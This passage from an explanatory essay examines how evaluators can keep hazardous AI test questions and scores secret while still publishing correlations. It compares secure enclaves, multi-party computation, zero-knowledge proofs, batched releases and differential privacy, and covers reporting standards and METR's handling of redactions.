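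Even so, time would be a bigger obstacle than money. If a hazardous test had 300 questions and each used 2,000 tokens, each model would take nearly four days at the trial's speed, compared with less than an hour on a GPU. Running the test on 20 such models would cost about $700, far less than writing it.

Size is a bigger problem, because Schnabl and colleagues had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave's memory. The compressed model scored 51.4% on MMLU, the general-knowledge exam, while the uncompressed model scored 58.9% on the GPU. This loss could make a dangerous model look safe, and it would distort a correlation if some models lost more than others. Newer GPUs can run enclaves, and Schnabl and colleagues expect them to reduce the overhead to about fivefold. But when they wrote, an enclave couldn't span several GPUs, and the largest models need several.

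The design publishes every model's score, so it would also need to change before it could be used to compute a correlation from secret scores. Each enclave could instead encrypt its score for another enclave, which would release only the correlation coefficient once it had all 20 scores.

Outsiders have to trust the company that makes an enclave's hardware, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves. Running the same test on two companies' hardware would make a false result harder to produce, but it would give anyone trying to steal the questions a second system to attack.

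### Calculating with hidden scores

Two evaluators may each have tested some of the models but be unwilling to share their scores, perhaps because a government has classified them. *Multi-party computation* lets the evaluators calculate a joint result without sharing the scores.

In the simplest version, the holder of a score splits it into random pieces that add up to the score. To hide a score of 62 from three servers, the holder could send them 417, 903 and 742. These add up to 2,062, and dropping the thousands leaves 62. Any one or two of the pieces look random. Each server adds up the pieces it has received for all 20 models, and the three subtotals combine into the true total.

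If the proxy scores x are public, calculating a correlation requires only three totals from the hazardous scores y: the sum of y, the sum of y² and the sum of x × y. Each holder can work out its own contributions before splitting them among the servers, so the calculation takes little computation. Publishing the totals would reveal the average hazardous score and its spread. The servers can avoid this by also doing the final division on hidden numbers, but that takes more computation.

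The method hides each score unless all three servers combine their pieces. It can't detect a false score, because a made-up score can be split into pieces just like a real one. It also requires someone to have already run the hazardous test. Running a whole language model on hidden pieces would protect the questions too, but would be far slower than running it normally.

A *zero-knowledge proof* addresses a different worry, that the evaluator miscalculated the correlation or made it up. It lets one party prove that a statement about secret data is true while revealing nothing else about the data. The evaluator would first publish commitments to the 20 hazardous scores. Software would then turn the correlation formula into a set of equations and produce a short proof that the committed scores satisfy them. Anyone could check the proof without seeing a score. With only 20 pairs of numbers,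 the calculation is tiny by the standards of the field.

Such a proof shows only that the sealed numbers correlate at 0.90. To show that the numbers are real scores, the evaluator would also have to prove that it ran each model on the sealed questions, and running a model takes billions of calculations for every word. Schnabl and colleagues say this kind of proof is orders of magnitude slower than their enclave.

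The existing work also mostly hides the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), whereas a hazardous evaluation needs to hide the questions. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proved that models with private weights had reached stated scores on public questions. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which is mainly about proving how a developer trained a language model, the auditor likewise knows the test text and the claimed result, and learns nothing about the weights except that they produce that result. For a model that anyone can download, the weights could be public and the questions secret, which is possible in principle but would take no less computation.

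All these techniques can replace trust in the evaluator's arithmetic, but they don't check the quality of the test, so somebody still has to read the questions. If models can guess half of the answers without seeing the questions, as they could with WMDP's biology section, an enclave will still sign the inflated scores and a zero-knowledge proof will still confirm their correlation. An evaluator could even get a valid proof for a test made up of trivia.

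### Results before and after a new model

Even an honest evaluator with perfect security can reveal a model's score on the hazardous test by publishing the average score before and after adding that model. Suppose the evaluator reports that 20 models average 50, then adds one model and reports that 21 models average 51. The new model must have scored 21 × 51 − 20 × 50 = 71.

A correlation leaks almost as much. Let r be the correlation across the first n models. Let a be the new model's proxy score and z its hazardous score, both measured in standard deviations from the average of the first n. The new correlation is

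r′ = (n × r + f × a × z) / √[(n + f × a²)(n + f × z²)], where f = n / (n + 1)

If the proxy scores are public, z is the only unknown, and the equation has at most two solutions.

For example, suppose the correlation is 0.90 across 20 models. The evaluator adds a model that is one standard deviation below average on the proxy, and the correlation falls to 0.81. The new model's hazardous score must be either about 1.0 standard deviation above average or 3.9 below it, and it is almost certainly the former because a score 3.9 below would be extraordinary. Rounding the correlations to two decimal places only widens the estimate to between 0.9 and 1.2 above average. A reader can therefore use the two published correlations to identify a model that looks weak on the proxy but is better than most at the dangerous task, which is information an attacker would want.

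The same trick works on individual questions. Bricman describes an attacker who is told only how many answers are correct. The attacker changes one answer and submits the set again, and if the total falls, the old answer was right. Evaluators should therefore limit how often anyone can submit answers to a secret test, even if they report only the total.

The easiest way to keep readers from working out a new model's hazardous-test score by comparing published results is to add models in batches. With five new models, the reader has one equation and five unknown scores. The evaluator should also fix the publication dates in advance and avoid publishing separate results for overlapping groups, such as "all models" and "all models except Anthropic's". Leaving out one developer at a time is still a good way to check whether a correlation is robust, so the second reviewer can run that check in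 private and report only whether the conclusion held.

### The price of noise

*Differential privacy* offers a stronger guarantee. The evaluator adds random noise to the result so that changing one model's score can change the probability of any published number by a factor of at most e^ε, where a smaller ε (epsilon) means more privacy. At ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, so someone who thought two possible scores for a model were equally likely could become at most 73% sure of either one after seeing the result.

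The amount of noise depends on how far one score can move the result. Suppose 20 models rank in exactly the same order on both tests, so that the rank correlation is 1. Now change the top model's hazardous score so that it comes last. Its rank moves by 19 places, and each of the other 19 models moves up by one. The standard formula, in which d is the difference between a model's two ranks, gives

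ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / [n(n² − 1)] = 1 − 6 × (19² + 19) / (20 × 399) ≈ 0.71

One score has changed the correlation by 0.29, so the largest possible change is at least that. The usual method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution whose scale is at least the largest possible change divided by the privacy parameter ε. The standard deviation of the noise is √2 times the scale, so at ε = 1 it is at least 0.40.

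This much noise would make the result unusable. If the true rank correlation were 0.90, the published figure would be below 0.50 about one time in eight, and more than a third of the time it would be above 1, which is impossible for a correlation. Having only 20 models would add further uncertainty.

Testing more models would reduce the noise, because the largest possible movement is 6 / (n + 1), but getting its standard deviation down to 0.05 would take about 170 models. Choosing ε = 5 would bring it down to 0.08 with only 20 models. However, the person who thought two scores equally likely could then become more than 99% sure of one of them, so this choice gives hardly any protection. Each further release also weakens the protection, since the values of ε add up.

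For a fixed group of 20 models, then, publishing one exact result is better than adding noise because it is more informative. The evaluator can avoid the comparison problem by waiting to publish again until it has a large batch of new models. Differential privacy would make more sense for a public service that answered many queries about hundreds of models.

### Choosing a method and reporting the result

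The methods protect different things, so evaluators can combine them.

| Method | What it protects | What outsiders still learn | What they have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted evaluator | Questions, answers, transcripts and individual scores | The coefficient and its interval | The evaluator and the second reviewer |
| Commitment with a random string | The sealed test, until the evaluator opens it | That a sealed test exists | The hash function |
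| Hashmark | Answers that are hard to guess | The questions and any score that people report | Developers' reports on closed models |
| Secure enclave | Questions from the developer, and the model from the evaluator | Whatever the agreed program releases | The hardware maker |
| Multi-party computation | Each holder's scores | The joint result | That the servers don't all collude, and that the scores are real |
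| Zero-knowledge proof | Sealed scores, or a model's weights | That the calculation is correct | That the sealed data are real, unless the proof covers the model runs |
| Batched releases | A new model's score | One result per batch | The evaluator |
| Differential privacy | Any single model's score | A noisy result | Whoever adds the noise |

For most hazardous evaluations, a trusted evaluator with a sealed test and a second reviewer is the best choice available now. An enclave is worth adding if the developer must not see the questions and the model is small enough to fit inside it.

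Much of what readers need to judge a secret test is safe to publish. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, has 28 criteria in six categories: how the test relates to a threat, how it was built and graded, how testers elicited the model's abilities, how the model performed, how people performed, and how the developer interprets the results. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three leading developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard. It argues that fuller public reporting would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements, whereas many details now go only to selected bodies such as government institutes.

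A trusted evaluator could meet most of these criteria without showing anyone a hazardous question. It could publish the number of questions, who wrote and checked them, how human experts scored, how often models refused, and how well models did when they saw only the answer options. It could also write a harmless sample question in the same format.

A correlation study also needs to describe its redactions, as METR's reports do. In its November 2026 assessment, METR listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, says that it describes every redaction important to its conclusions. That review found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold, so METR's right to publish didn't depend on a favorable result. METR's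 *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

An evaluator who has seen the hidden material can also judge whether the company was right to hide it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found that the redactions were justified on balance and that Anthropic had marked them accurately. METR (2026) assessed five redacted passages in a later report against four criteria. The second reviewer of a hazardous test could also judge whether the redactions were justified, and state whether anything in the withheld questions or transcripts should change how readers interpret the correlation coefficient.
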